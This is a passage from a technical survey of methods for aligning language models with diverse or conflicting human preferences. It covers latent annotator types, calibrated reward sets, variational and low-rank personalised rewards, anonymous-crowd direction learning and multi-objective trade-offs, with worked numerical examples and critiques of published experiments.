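| Mean and variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

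The standard model ranked a harmful answer first in 47 of the 187 cases, while the categorical model with the cautious score, trained on the same data, did so in 25. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell by 2 percentage points. All of the improvement came from the cautious score, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked answers by their means. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

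Caution works here because harmful answers score well on one criterion and badly on the other. But caution would not help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Information about the grant is worth −1 to 80% of students, so its 0.01 quantile is −1, and the cautious choice is to leave it out. Ranking the two answers by their predicted means wouldn't help either, because in the bell-curve model, an answer that wins fewer than half of its comparisons with another must have the lower mean.

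A predicted spread shows that people differ, but not what any particular person wants. The loss treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both. The model might learn that opinions vary about both the technical and the plain answer to a medical question, but not that people who like one tend to dislike the other, or that those who like the technical answer are doctors.

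### Sorting annotators into types

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) looks for groups instead. It assumes that every annotator belongs to one of $K$ types and trains a separate policy for each. The method combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case each annotator's type. It starts with $K$ copies of the reference policy and alternates between two steps.

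The first step estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice according to the implicit reward of policy $k$. Suppose there are two equally common types and an annotator has made three choices. The first policy gives those choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, which multiply to 0.336. The second gives them 40%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to 0.06. The annotator therefore has an 85% chance of belonging to the first type.

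The second step retrains each policy with DPO, using these probabilities as weights. The annotator's three choices have a weight of 0.85 in the first policy's training and 0.15 in the second's. Each type's share is then re-estimated as the average of its weights over all annotators. The retrained policies give a sharper estimate of which type each annotator belongs to, and the cycle repeats. Chidambaram and colleagues ran it five times.

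Nobody has to specify the groups or their members, but the dataset should record which choices came from the same annotator. If each annotator made only one choice, the product has a single factor and the estimates are much less precise.

If all the policies started out identical and all the types were equally common, every annotator would fit every type equally well, and the policies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start with a rough grouping from a standard clustering algorithm, and they warn that the final result can depend on it. The developer also has to choose the number of types, and Chidambaram and colleagues chose four after comparing results on held-out data, even in an experiment where the simulated population had three.

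### Why three options reveal more than two

Even unlimited data may not determine the mix of types. Suppose half of a population scores answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. If each person compares only one pair, the choices split 50–50 whichever pair we show, because the two halves cancel out. They would also split 50–50 if everyone were indifferent, or if the halves had opposite views about some other quality of the answers. Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that one two-way choice per person is not generally enough to identify the mix of preferences, however many people take part.

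Now let each person choose a favourite from all three. Under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Second half | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Whole population | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Population with no preferences | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The divided population rarely picks B, because B is nobody's favourite, so its data no longer look like indifference. Each person's top choice is enough to show this without a full ranking.

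Chidambaram and colleagues get the general result from a theorem that econometricians proved in 2012. Under this theorem, one choice per person among three or more options determines the whole distribution of preferences, even if people vary continuously and don't fall into types. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style, and the answers must vary enough in all of those features. The answers that people see must also be unrelated to their preferences, and extremely strong preferences must not be too common. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, so developers can't use it to work out how many to recruit. It is not known whether the result holds for language models, whose reward functions are not simple weighted sums.

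Two-way choices can still work if each person makes many of them. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of ten features, their exact odds of choosing each option in ten sufficiently different pairs determine all ten weights. Realistic reward models have far more features, so the number of comparisons needed soon becomes impractical unless preferences have a simpler structure.

### Tests with simulated annotators

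Chidambaram and colleagues built one experiment around the hard case. They defined three artificial personalities by their weights on five personality traits. The first two, each 30% of the population, were exact opposites. The third made up the remaining 40%. Each simulated person chose once, from either two or three phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies on the results. For each personality, they then found the policy that suited it best and measured how often that policy ranked test answers correctly:

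| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Expectation-maximisation, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Expectation-maximisation, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two options, accuracy on the opposing personalities was close to chance, as the theory predicts. Adding a third option raised it to 58%, still far below what DPO achieved when it was given the types. Part of that gain may be unrelated to identifiability, because a choice among three phrases also provides more information than a choice between two. A simpler clustering method improved by about 1 or 2 points with three-way choices.

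Chidambaram and colleagues describe expectation-maximisation with three options as the best method overall, but ordinary DPO did better on the third personality. This makes sense because the preferences of the opposite personalities largely cancel out in the pooled data, leaving those of the third.

The other experiment used country-level opinion polls. The researchers simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions in proportion to their country's poll results. Expectation-maximisation averaged 73.5% accuracy across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. The difference was larger in the reward margin, the average gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. For Britain, for example, the margin was 0.85 with expectation-maximisation and 0.61 with ordinary DPO. A larger margin means that a policy separates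 the answers more strongly, but here the policy ranked hardly any more of them correctly.

In both experiments, the researchers used each group's own test data to find its best policy. The results therefore show whether the set contains a suitable policy for each group, but not whether a chatbot could choose the right one for a new user. Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a fairness rule for merging the policies into one.

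### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small set of reward functions, with weights that add up to 1, without trying to find the real groups. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. For example, if 70% of people prefer A, functions with 70% of the weight should score A above B.

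Such a set can represent disagreements that a single score cannot. Three equally weighted functions, one for each group's ranking, reproduce the 2-to-1 cycle from the three-group example. They could not reproduce a cycle in which each answer beats the next 75% of the time, because no mixture of consistent rankings can.

The method doesn't require data on who made which choice, but it does require several people's votes on each pair, and many preference datasets keep only the majority's verdict. Even with perfect data, several sets can fit equally well, because different mixes of rankings can produce the same percentages for every pair. These sets may give different estimates of how many people would put each answer first. Halpern and colleagues conclude, much as Chidambaram and colleagues do, that developers would have to ask people to rank answers or choose the best of several.

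A small set of reward functions can be well calibrated. If you draw $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally, as in an opinion poll, the expected squared error is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, that bound is 0.01, or a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. In practice, though, nobody can observe people's reward functions directly, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt.

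Some functions in the set might represent extreme views that almost nobody shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If even the best single function disagrees with a random person a quarter of the time, the theorem guarantees only that removing the functions that disagree more than three-quarters of the time would shift the predicted shares by at most 50 percentage points.

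In practice, the procedure builds the set one function at a time. The first reward model trains on the observed shares. If it favours A on a pair where 70% of people prefer A, it counts as predicting 100%, which is 30 points too high. The second model trains on these errors, so it learns to favour B on that pair. The procedure then recalculates the weights, ideally giving the first model 70% and the second 30%, and continues with the remaining error.

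Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets, three with human votes and one with simulated votes, and trained eight reward models on each. Sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it treats a single function as predicting 100% for whichever answer it scores higher, although the Bradley-Terry formula would turn the same scores into percentages. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, the best such prediction has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.137, while predicting 50% gives 0.017. Predicting 50% for everything beats the benchmark whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was in two of the four datasets. A fairer test would compare the sets of functions with one ordinary reward model that predicts percentages.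 The functions did rank answers differently, but models trained on leftover errors might also differ because they fit noise in the votes. In two of the three human datasets, most pairs had about four votes or fewer.

Developers can train one policy on each function. The chatbot could then show the user one answer from each policy, merge the answers into one, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. In the student-aid example, a calibrated set would give 20% of the weight to functions that favour mentioning the grant. A chatbot that picked policies at random would therefore mention it about 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the single reward function. But a low-income student would be no more likely to hear about it than a rich one. Halpern and colleagues also suggest choosing the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared, which would help students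 who know what to ask for.

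## Inferring one person's preferences from a few comparisons

A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask a chatbot about it, but the student's choices between answers may still show that the information would help. In the student-aid example with Bradley-Terry noise, the 20% of students who benefit almost always pick an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 80% pick it 27% of the time. A student who picks such an answer in a single comparison has a 48% chance of being someone who benefits. The chance rises to 78% if the student picks such an answer in two comparisons out of two, and to 93% in three out of three.

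This calculation assumes that we already know the groups and what each one values. The methods below instead learn from data how people differ. They describe each person with a latent variable, a list of numbers that can vary continuously, rather than assigning everyone to one of a few types.

### An encoder for a person's choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning, which uses two networks. An encoder takes several labelled pairs from one person and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector $z$. A reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. Given $z$, choices follow the usual Bradley-Terry model.

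In the version for language, a language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small network combines the two embeddings in each labelled pair, and an attention layer merges the pairs into a mean and a variance for every entry of $z$. To score a new answer, the reward model combines the answer's embedding with a value of $z$ drawn from the distribution with that mean and variance. A person who has labelled few pairs, or uninformative ones, should get a wide distribution, and one whose labels clearly indicate a particular set of preferences should get a narrow one.

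Training requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no names, demographics or descriptions of what the person likes. Ideally, it would maximise the probability of everyone's choices averaged over all possible values of $z$. That average is too expensive to compute, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]\;-\;\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

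Here $C$ is the set of labelled pairs from one person, and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is high when values of $z$ drawn from $q$ predict the person's choices well. The second term penalises $q$ for moving away from $p(z)$, a bell curve that is the same for everybody. This penalty keeps different people's vectors in one region, so that a vector drawn at random from $p(z)$ should correspond to a plausible person. The bound holds when the weight $\kappa$ is 1, but developers can change it.

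Suppose $z$ is a single number and $p(z)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder gives someone a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty at $\kappa = 1$ is 1.44. If knowing $z$ raises the predicted probability of each choice from 50% to 88%, the first term improves by 0.57 per comparison. The information is then worth encoding only if it helps predict at least three comparisons.

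This trade-off can lead to posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives everyone nearly the same distribution and the reward model ignores $z$, so the method reduces to a single reward for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) checks for collapse by reversing all of a person's choices to create an imaginary person with the opposite taste. When the encoder worked, the mean of $z$ flipped to its mirror image and the variance stayed the same, whereas neither changed when it had collapsed. The paper also uses this mirror property in a new training method.

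In their main language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0, which removes the penalty. The results therefore show that an encoder can extract preferences from labelled pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether the penalty helps or whether the width of the distribution reliably measures uncertainty.

### Putting people's rewards on the same scale

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards could have very different scales for different values of $z$. This is likely in part because their simulated people never contradicted themselves. If someone always picks the same one of two answers, a reward gap of 20 points between them fits the choices only slightly better than a gap of 2, so the size of the gap depends more on the details of training than on the person.

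This causes trouble when one policy has to learn from everybody's rewards. Someone whose scores run from 0 to 20 has ten times as much effect on the total as someone whose scores run from 0 to 2. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with a win probability:

$$\tilde r(y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid z)\big]$$

The new reward is the average chance that this person would prefer $y$ to an alternative $y'$ from a fixed sample. It is that person's Borda count, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one person scores three alternatives 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 10 and 20. Comparing each alternative with all three, including itself, gives the first person rewards of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 and the second 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The second person's range falls from ten times the width of the first's to about 1.6 times.

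In a simulated maze, policies trained on win probabilities succeeded more often than those trained on raw scores. Dividing each person's scores by that person's average worked very badly. But win probabilities give people similar scales only by convention. If one person cared ten times as much as another, converting their scores to win probabilities would remove most of the difference. The rewards also depend on the sample of alternatives, as Borda counts do.

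### Choosing which questions to ask

Some comparisons reveal much more about a person's preferences than others do. Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset called Pets with two simulated people, who both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. Only a comparison of dogs and cats shows which of them is answering.

They automatically choose the set of questions whose answers would carry the most information about $z$. They draw many random sets of two to eight questions and run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). A set is informative if different answers would produce clearly different distributions over $z$. In a simulated control task, half as many questions chosen this way gave the same performance as random ones.

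The search runs once, after training, so every new person gets the same questionnaire. A questionnaire that adapted to earlier answers could do better, because the answer to the first question may make the second redundant.

### How well it worked on constructed people

For the language tests, Poddar and colleagues constructed people from UltraFeedback, the dataset in which an AI model rated answers on four criteria. One simulated person always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. The researchers then removed every pair on which the two agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs. A second dataset had four people, one for each criterion, and excluded the pairs on which all four agreed. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

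| Simulated people | Language model | Single reward | Distributional (mean and variance) | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Two | Llama 2, 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| Four | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The single reward did so badly because of the filtering. If two people disagree about every pair, a score that ignores who is asking can be right for only one of them each time, so its overall accuracy is about 50%. The 25-point gain comes from a dataset made up entirely of disagreements, and it would be much smaller on the unfiltered data.

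With one person, whose choices all followed honesty, the ordinary reward model and the latent one both reached 77%. The latent model came close to that with two people, so inferring which of them was answering lowered its score only a little. With four people, it fell well short of 77%. Each person answered between two and eight questions from a fixed pool, and some of those questions could not distinguish between people because the people's criteria favoured the same answer.

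The method worked well even when some answers were wrong. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers to these questions, it still predicted choices better than the other models. When they reversed half, so that the answers carried no information, it predicted them only as well as the single reward.

Everyone in the tests followed criteria the model had seen in training, so the encoder only had to recognise one of two or four known tastes, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar one. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues also tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot.

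For simulated robots, the policy takes $z$ as an input and learns from rewards for many random values of $z$. At test time, the encoder estimates $z$ from a new person's choices, and the policy acts on that estimate without further training. In the maze, some people wanted the robot to go to one place and others wanted it to go to another. A single reward for everyone averaged the two goals and led the robot to the wrong place. The policy that used $z$ did almost as well as one that was told the goal. It also beat the alternatives when there were ten possible goals.

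Another task was to put a bowl in the right place in a simulated home. Even with 100 people, each with their own ranking of five locations, the latent method clearly outperformed a single reward. In a tidying task, where people sorted kitchen objects by either material or function, accuracy rose with the number of questions.

### Sharing a few reward directions

An encoder has to learn how any set of choices maps to a latent vector. Low-rank models do something simpler, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapt to language models in *LoRe*. They assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few reward functions:

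$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u1}R_1(x,y)+w_{u2}R_2(x,y)+\dots+w_{uB}R_B(x,y)$$

The functions $R_1$ to $R_B$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights are specific to person $u$. Recommendation systems use the same idea to predict from a few ratings which films someone will like. They don't need to learn each viewer's opinion of every film separately, because viewers' tastes overlap.

Training fits the shared functions and the weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's choices, so nobody has to decide in advance what the functions measure. For a new person, the shared functions stay fixed and only the weights change. Bose and colleagues work with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so fitting a separate linear reward for someone would mean estimating 4,096 weights, rather than the five needed with five shared functions. In one simulation, they used nine comparisons from each new person.

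The assumption is restrictive when some people prefer a middle value to either extreme. Of the three groups who judged summaries by length, one preferred short summaries, one long and one medium. A weight on length can favour longer summaries or shorter ones, but it can't favour medium ones over both. The model would need another shared function, such as closeness to medium length. Bose and colleagues also describe an alternative called PAL. One version of it gives each person an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from that point, so it can represent a preference for medium length directly.

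### Why the weights need a minus sign

LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1. This causes a problem when two people want opposite things. Suppose the only shared function gives a detailed answer 1 point and a brief one −1. Ana, who prefers detail, picks the detailed answer 88% of the time, and Ben, who prefers brevity, picks it 12% of the time.

With one function, both people's weights have to be 1. The model predicts that both pick the detailed answer 88% of the time, which is right for Ana and badly wrong for Ben. Letting Ben's weight fall to 0 would only bring his prediction to 50%. There are two ways to represent him:

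| | Weight on $R$, negative weights allowed | Weights on $R$ and $-R$, all non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Ben | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Someone who doesn't care | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* with 60 simulated people, who disagreed on more than a third of the pairs they judged. With one shared function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, no better than guessing. A model with signed weights predicted 89% correctly. LoRe also reached 89% with two functions, as we would expect if the second acted as the opposite of the first.

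Their model splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it. A new person's deviation is zero until they have made some choices, so their weights start at the average, which is a sensible default. Researchers can also measure how much the personal deviations add by setting them all to zero and checking how far accuracy falls.

The weights can predict someone's choices accurately without describing what they care about. Weights of 3 and 1 on $R_1$ and $R_2$ give the same reward as weights of 2 and 1 on $R_1+R_2$ and $R_1-R_2$. If weights can take any sign, the choices can't determine which pair of functions is the real one, so it would be a mistake to label one function "helpfulness" and treat a person's weight on it as a finding about that person. Even in the favourable simulation, the method matched only about half of the people to their own true direction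 rather than someone else's.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that the code released with LoRe formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, while chosen answers were plain text. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. This inflated the published accuracies, so they are poor evidence for the method, but the argument about signs doesn't depend on them.

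### Putting the latent variable in the policy

Personalised DPO, described in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), skips the reward model and gives the latent variable directly to the language model. Each person has a learned embedding, a short sequence of vectors (ten in the paper's experiments) that the system places before the prompt as if they were extra words. Training adjusts these vectors and the language model together.

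The implicit reward now depends on the person:

$$\hat r_u(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss has two parts, which both use the same comparison:

$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(\hat r_u(x,y_w)-\hat r_u(x,y_l)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\hat r_0(x,y_w)-\hat r_0(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss with person $u$'s embedding in front of the prompt. The second part uses a generic embedding, labelled 0, which everyone shares. This embedding is trained on all the comparisons as if they were anonymous, so it represents roughly the preferences that ordinary DPO would learn. Li and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight in their simulations.

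Storing a separate embedding for each person takes a lot of space. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, an embedding of ten vectors contains about 41,000 numbers, so 1,500 people need about 61 million. Li and colleagues also offer a low-rank version, in which each person's embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones. With ten shared embeddings, the total falls to about 425,000 numbers, including ten weights for each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used this version in *PRISM-X*, an experiment with real participants.

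Personalised DPO is less suited to new users than the other methods are. Someone not in the training data gets the generic embedding and therefore generic answers, unless they describe their preferences in words. One could hold the language model fixed and fit a new embedding to a few of the new user's choices, much as LoRe fits new weights, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

In the first experiment, ten simulated people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. A model trained with ordinary DPO learned to write longer summaries for everybody. The personalised model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three.

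Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, because if the shorter text always wins, the best text has no words. The result shows that the embeddings separated the two groups, since no summary in the training data was empty. It also shows DPO's weakness with one-sided choices. People who prefer shorter summaries don't want empty ones, but the training data had no comparisons that could show this. Personalisation makes one-sided choices more common, because one person's labels are usually more consistent than a crowd's.

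A second experiment used six simulated people with different tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. GPT-4 judged the answers according to each person's taste, and chose the personalised model's answers over those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time on average. It chose them 70% of the time over answers from a model given a written description of the person's taste. That model had no preference training, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning tastes from choices instead of from a description.

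### Why the people in the data have to differ

Disagreement makes the data harder to use when developers fit a single reward, but they need it when they fit shared reward directions. They can't learn a direction from the data if it affects nobody's choices.

Suppose answers vary in detail and humour, and everybody in the training data cares only about detail, though some may care more than others. A model could not learn to recognise a funny answer from any number of their comparisons, so it would fail for a new person who cares about humour. Now suppose the data come from two people who both like detail, but one likes humour and the other dislikes it. The model could learn to recognise both detail and humour from their combined choices, even though neither person cares only about humour.

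Kang (2026) makes this precise in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. Under the theorem, people's weights must together span every reward direction in which a small change could alter somebody's best answer, but they need not cover differences that never change which answer is best.

If the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate has a limited total loss, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. When learning from a fixed dataset, the condition makes the amount of data needed grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% would then take about 1.5 times as much data, compared with ten times as much if the amount grew with $1/\varepsilon$.

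Kang assumes a fixed set of people, rewards that are weighted sums of shared features, and a clear margin between each person's best answer and the next best. These fast rates depend heavily on the margin, which is doubtful for tasks like writing poems, where many answers may be almost equally good. The theorem also concerns learning the shared directions. Once a model has learned them, it can adapt to a new person after a few choices, even if that person resembles nobody else, as long as their taste is a mixture of those directions.

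Varied data may still not produce varied directions. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that combine several small scoring heads, called experts, with weights that depend on the prompt. Under the usual training objective, the experts learned similar scores and the model weighted them almost equally on every prompt. The researchers added penalties that made the experts less correlated and encouraged the model to rely on one or two of them at a time. Adapting the weights to new preferences with 50 examples then raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same model without the penalties. In another test, however, overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

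### Directions from an anonymous crowd

Variational preference learning, LoRe and personalised DPO all need training data that record which comparisons came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), learns directions from anonymous comparisons of robot trajectories, and only the new person's answers have to be linked to an individual.

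First, an encoder that needs no preference labels turns each trajectory into a vector. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences to find the directions in which they vary most. It keeps both orientations of each direction, for the same reason that LoRe needs $R$ and $-R$.

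A new person then compares some pairs, and each direction gets a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to that person's choices. If one direction gives every choice a probability of 80%, its opposite gives each 20%. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first direction has a net weight of 0.6. These weights produce a reward function for that person, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

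PCA can find a direction on which a crowd is evenly split, whereas a single reward would average the disagreement away. If half the crowd prefers fast driving and half prefers slow, the differences in speed between the chosen and rejected options are positive for one half and negative for the other. These differences average to zero, but PCA can still find the direction because they vary widely.

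But that spread hardly depends on anyone's preferences. If two trajectories differ in speed by 3 units, the difference is +3 or −3 depending on which one the person chose, and its square is 9 either way. Choices affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. When people are evenly divided, that average is close to zero, so randomly relabelling every comparison would produce almost the same directions. The anonymous version of P3L therefore mainly learns how the trajectories differ. In the simulations, these differences were closely related to what people cared about. In text, the largest differences might be in topic or length, and the leading directions could miss a preference about something subtler.

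Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated people who each cared about a single objective, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. They also tried a version that used annotator identities to train the encoder. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Task | Questions per new person | Single reward | Variational preference learning | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
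|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching for a target | 60 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Humanoid movement | 250 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Kitchen, four chores | 180 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

The anonymous version beat the single reward on every task, though by less than 2 points on humanoid movement. Variational preference learning did no better than a single reward, and Kalra and colleagues report that it had posterior collapse in the larger tasks. These tests also used far more questions than the two to eight in the language tests of variational preference learning. On the reaching task, P3L stayed near 90% with fewer questions.

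Better predictions didn't always produce better behaviour. In the kitchen with four chores, policies trained on the anonymous version's rewards did the right chore 5% of the time, compared with 10% for variational preference learning and 66% for P3L with identities. But policies from the anonymous version did better than both alternatives at reaching for a target.

Kalra and colleagues also left some people out of training and then introduced them as new users whose objective nobody in the crowd had shared. With 30 questions, the anonymous version predicted 78% of their choices in the driving task and 94% in the reaching task. This may be because P3L finds its directions using trajectories that differ in the relevant way, and the data can include these even if nobody in the crowd cared about the difference.

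### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility proof

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. P3L is compatible with that proof because it uses the anonymous data for a different purpose and infers what a person wants from that person's own choices, which are not anonymous. It never estimates how many people hold a preference, how strongly they hold it, or which answer is best on average.

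In the two-town example, half of the residents of each town prefer A and half prefer B, but B is better on average in Northtown and A is better on average in Southtown. P3L would find the same direction in both towns, the one that separates A from B. A resident who answered a few questions would then get a reward that favoured the right answer for them. But P3L still could not be used to determine which town the anonymous data came from.

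A developer who wanted the average could ask a random sample of residents the questions and average their rewards. The proof would no longer apply, because this would go beyond anonymous data, but the rewards would still need a common scale. P3L makes each person's weights add up to 1 before cancelling opposite directions, but this convention doesn't measure how much each person cares.

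## Conflicts between objectives and between tasks

Even people who agreed about everything would have conflicting objectives. They might all want a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, or a summary to be complete and short, but an answer that does better on one criterion often does worse on the other. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had judged which summary in each pair was better, and they chose the longer one in 60% of the pairs.

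Developers can ask people to judge each criterion separately. BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers to risky prompts, has one label for which of two answers is more helpful and another for which is more harmless. The criterion is then known, whereas it was hidden context in the experiment that mixed the two kinds of label. But someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness.

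### Weights and the Pareto front

With separate labels, each answer can have a vector reward, which is a list with one score per objective. The usual way to train on it is to give each objective a weight and add up the results:

$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

A weighted sum of reward functions is an ordinary reward function, so RLHF works as before. Developers who want to offer different balances between objectives can train several policies with different weights.

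One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other answer dominates. Policies also have a Pareto front, based on their average scores.

Training a policy for every set of weights is expensive, and Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, prove that it is unnecessary in theory. If developers have trained one policy per objective, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy, the best policy for a weighted sum is their weighted geometric mean:

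$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(y \mid x)^{w_2}$$

Suppose the helpful policy answers a risky question 90% of the time and refuses 10%, while the harmless policy answers 20% of the time and refuses 80%. With equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities of answering and take the square root, which gives 0.424. The same calculation for refusing gives 0.283. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives a 60% chance of answering and a 40% chance of refusing.

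### A balanced answer that no weights select

Suppose there are three possible answers to a risky question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10 | 0 |
| General advice with warnings | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

All three are on the Pareto front. The general advice always has a weighted score of 4, because its two scores are equal. The full instructions score more than 4 whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 40%, and the refusal scores more than 4 whenever that weight is below 60%. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the general advice never comes first.

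On a graph of the two scores, the general advice lies below the straight line joining the other two answers. If it scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted score at any weight between 40% and 60%.

If all three answers start out equally likely, a policy trained with equal weights and $\beta = 0.25$ gives the general advice 0.9% of the time. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to give full instructions or refuse. Its average score is about 5 on each objective, which is higher than the general advice scores on either. If only averages matter, the equal weights are adequate, and there is no dent in the trade-off curve because a policy can mix answers in any proportion. But refusing one person doesn't undo the harm from giving another full instructions.

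Other ways of combining scores, such as weighted Tchebycheff scoring, can select the balanced answer. This method compares each answer with an ideal one, here 10 on both objectives, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights it picks the general advice, which falls 6 points short on each objective, while the other answers fall 10 points short on one. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses this rule to improve the software around AI agents, notes that the rule's advantage matters only when objectives trade off. In one of its tests, a single candidate was best on both.

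Such rules can also be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how several non-linear combinations failed in practice with PPO. One produced training signals too noisy for PPO's usual safeguards to control.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Another approach is to maximise one objective while keeping the other within a limit. Engineers had long used such constraints in control problems, and Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues presented in 2024, applied the idea to language models. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then solves

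$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

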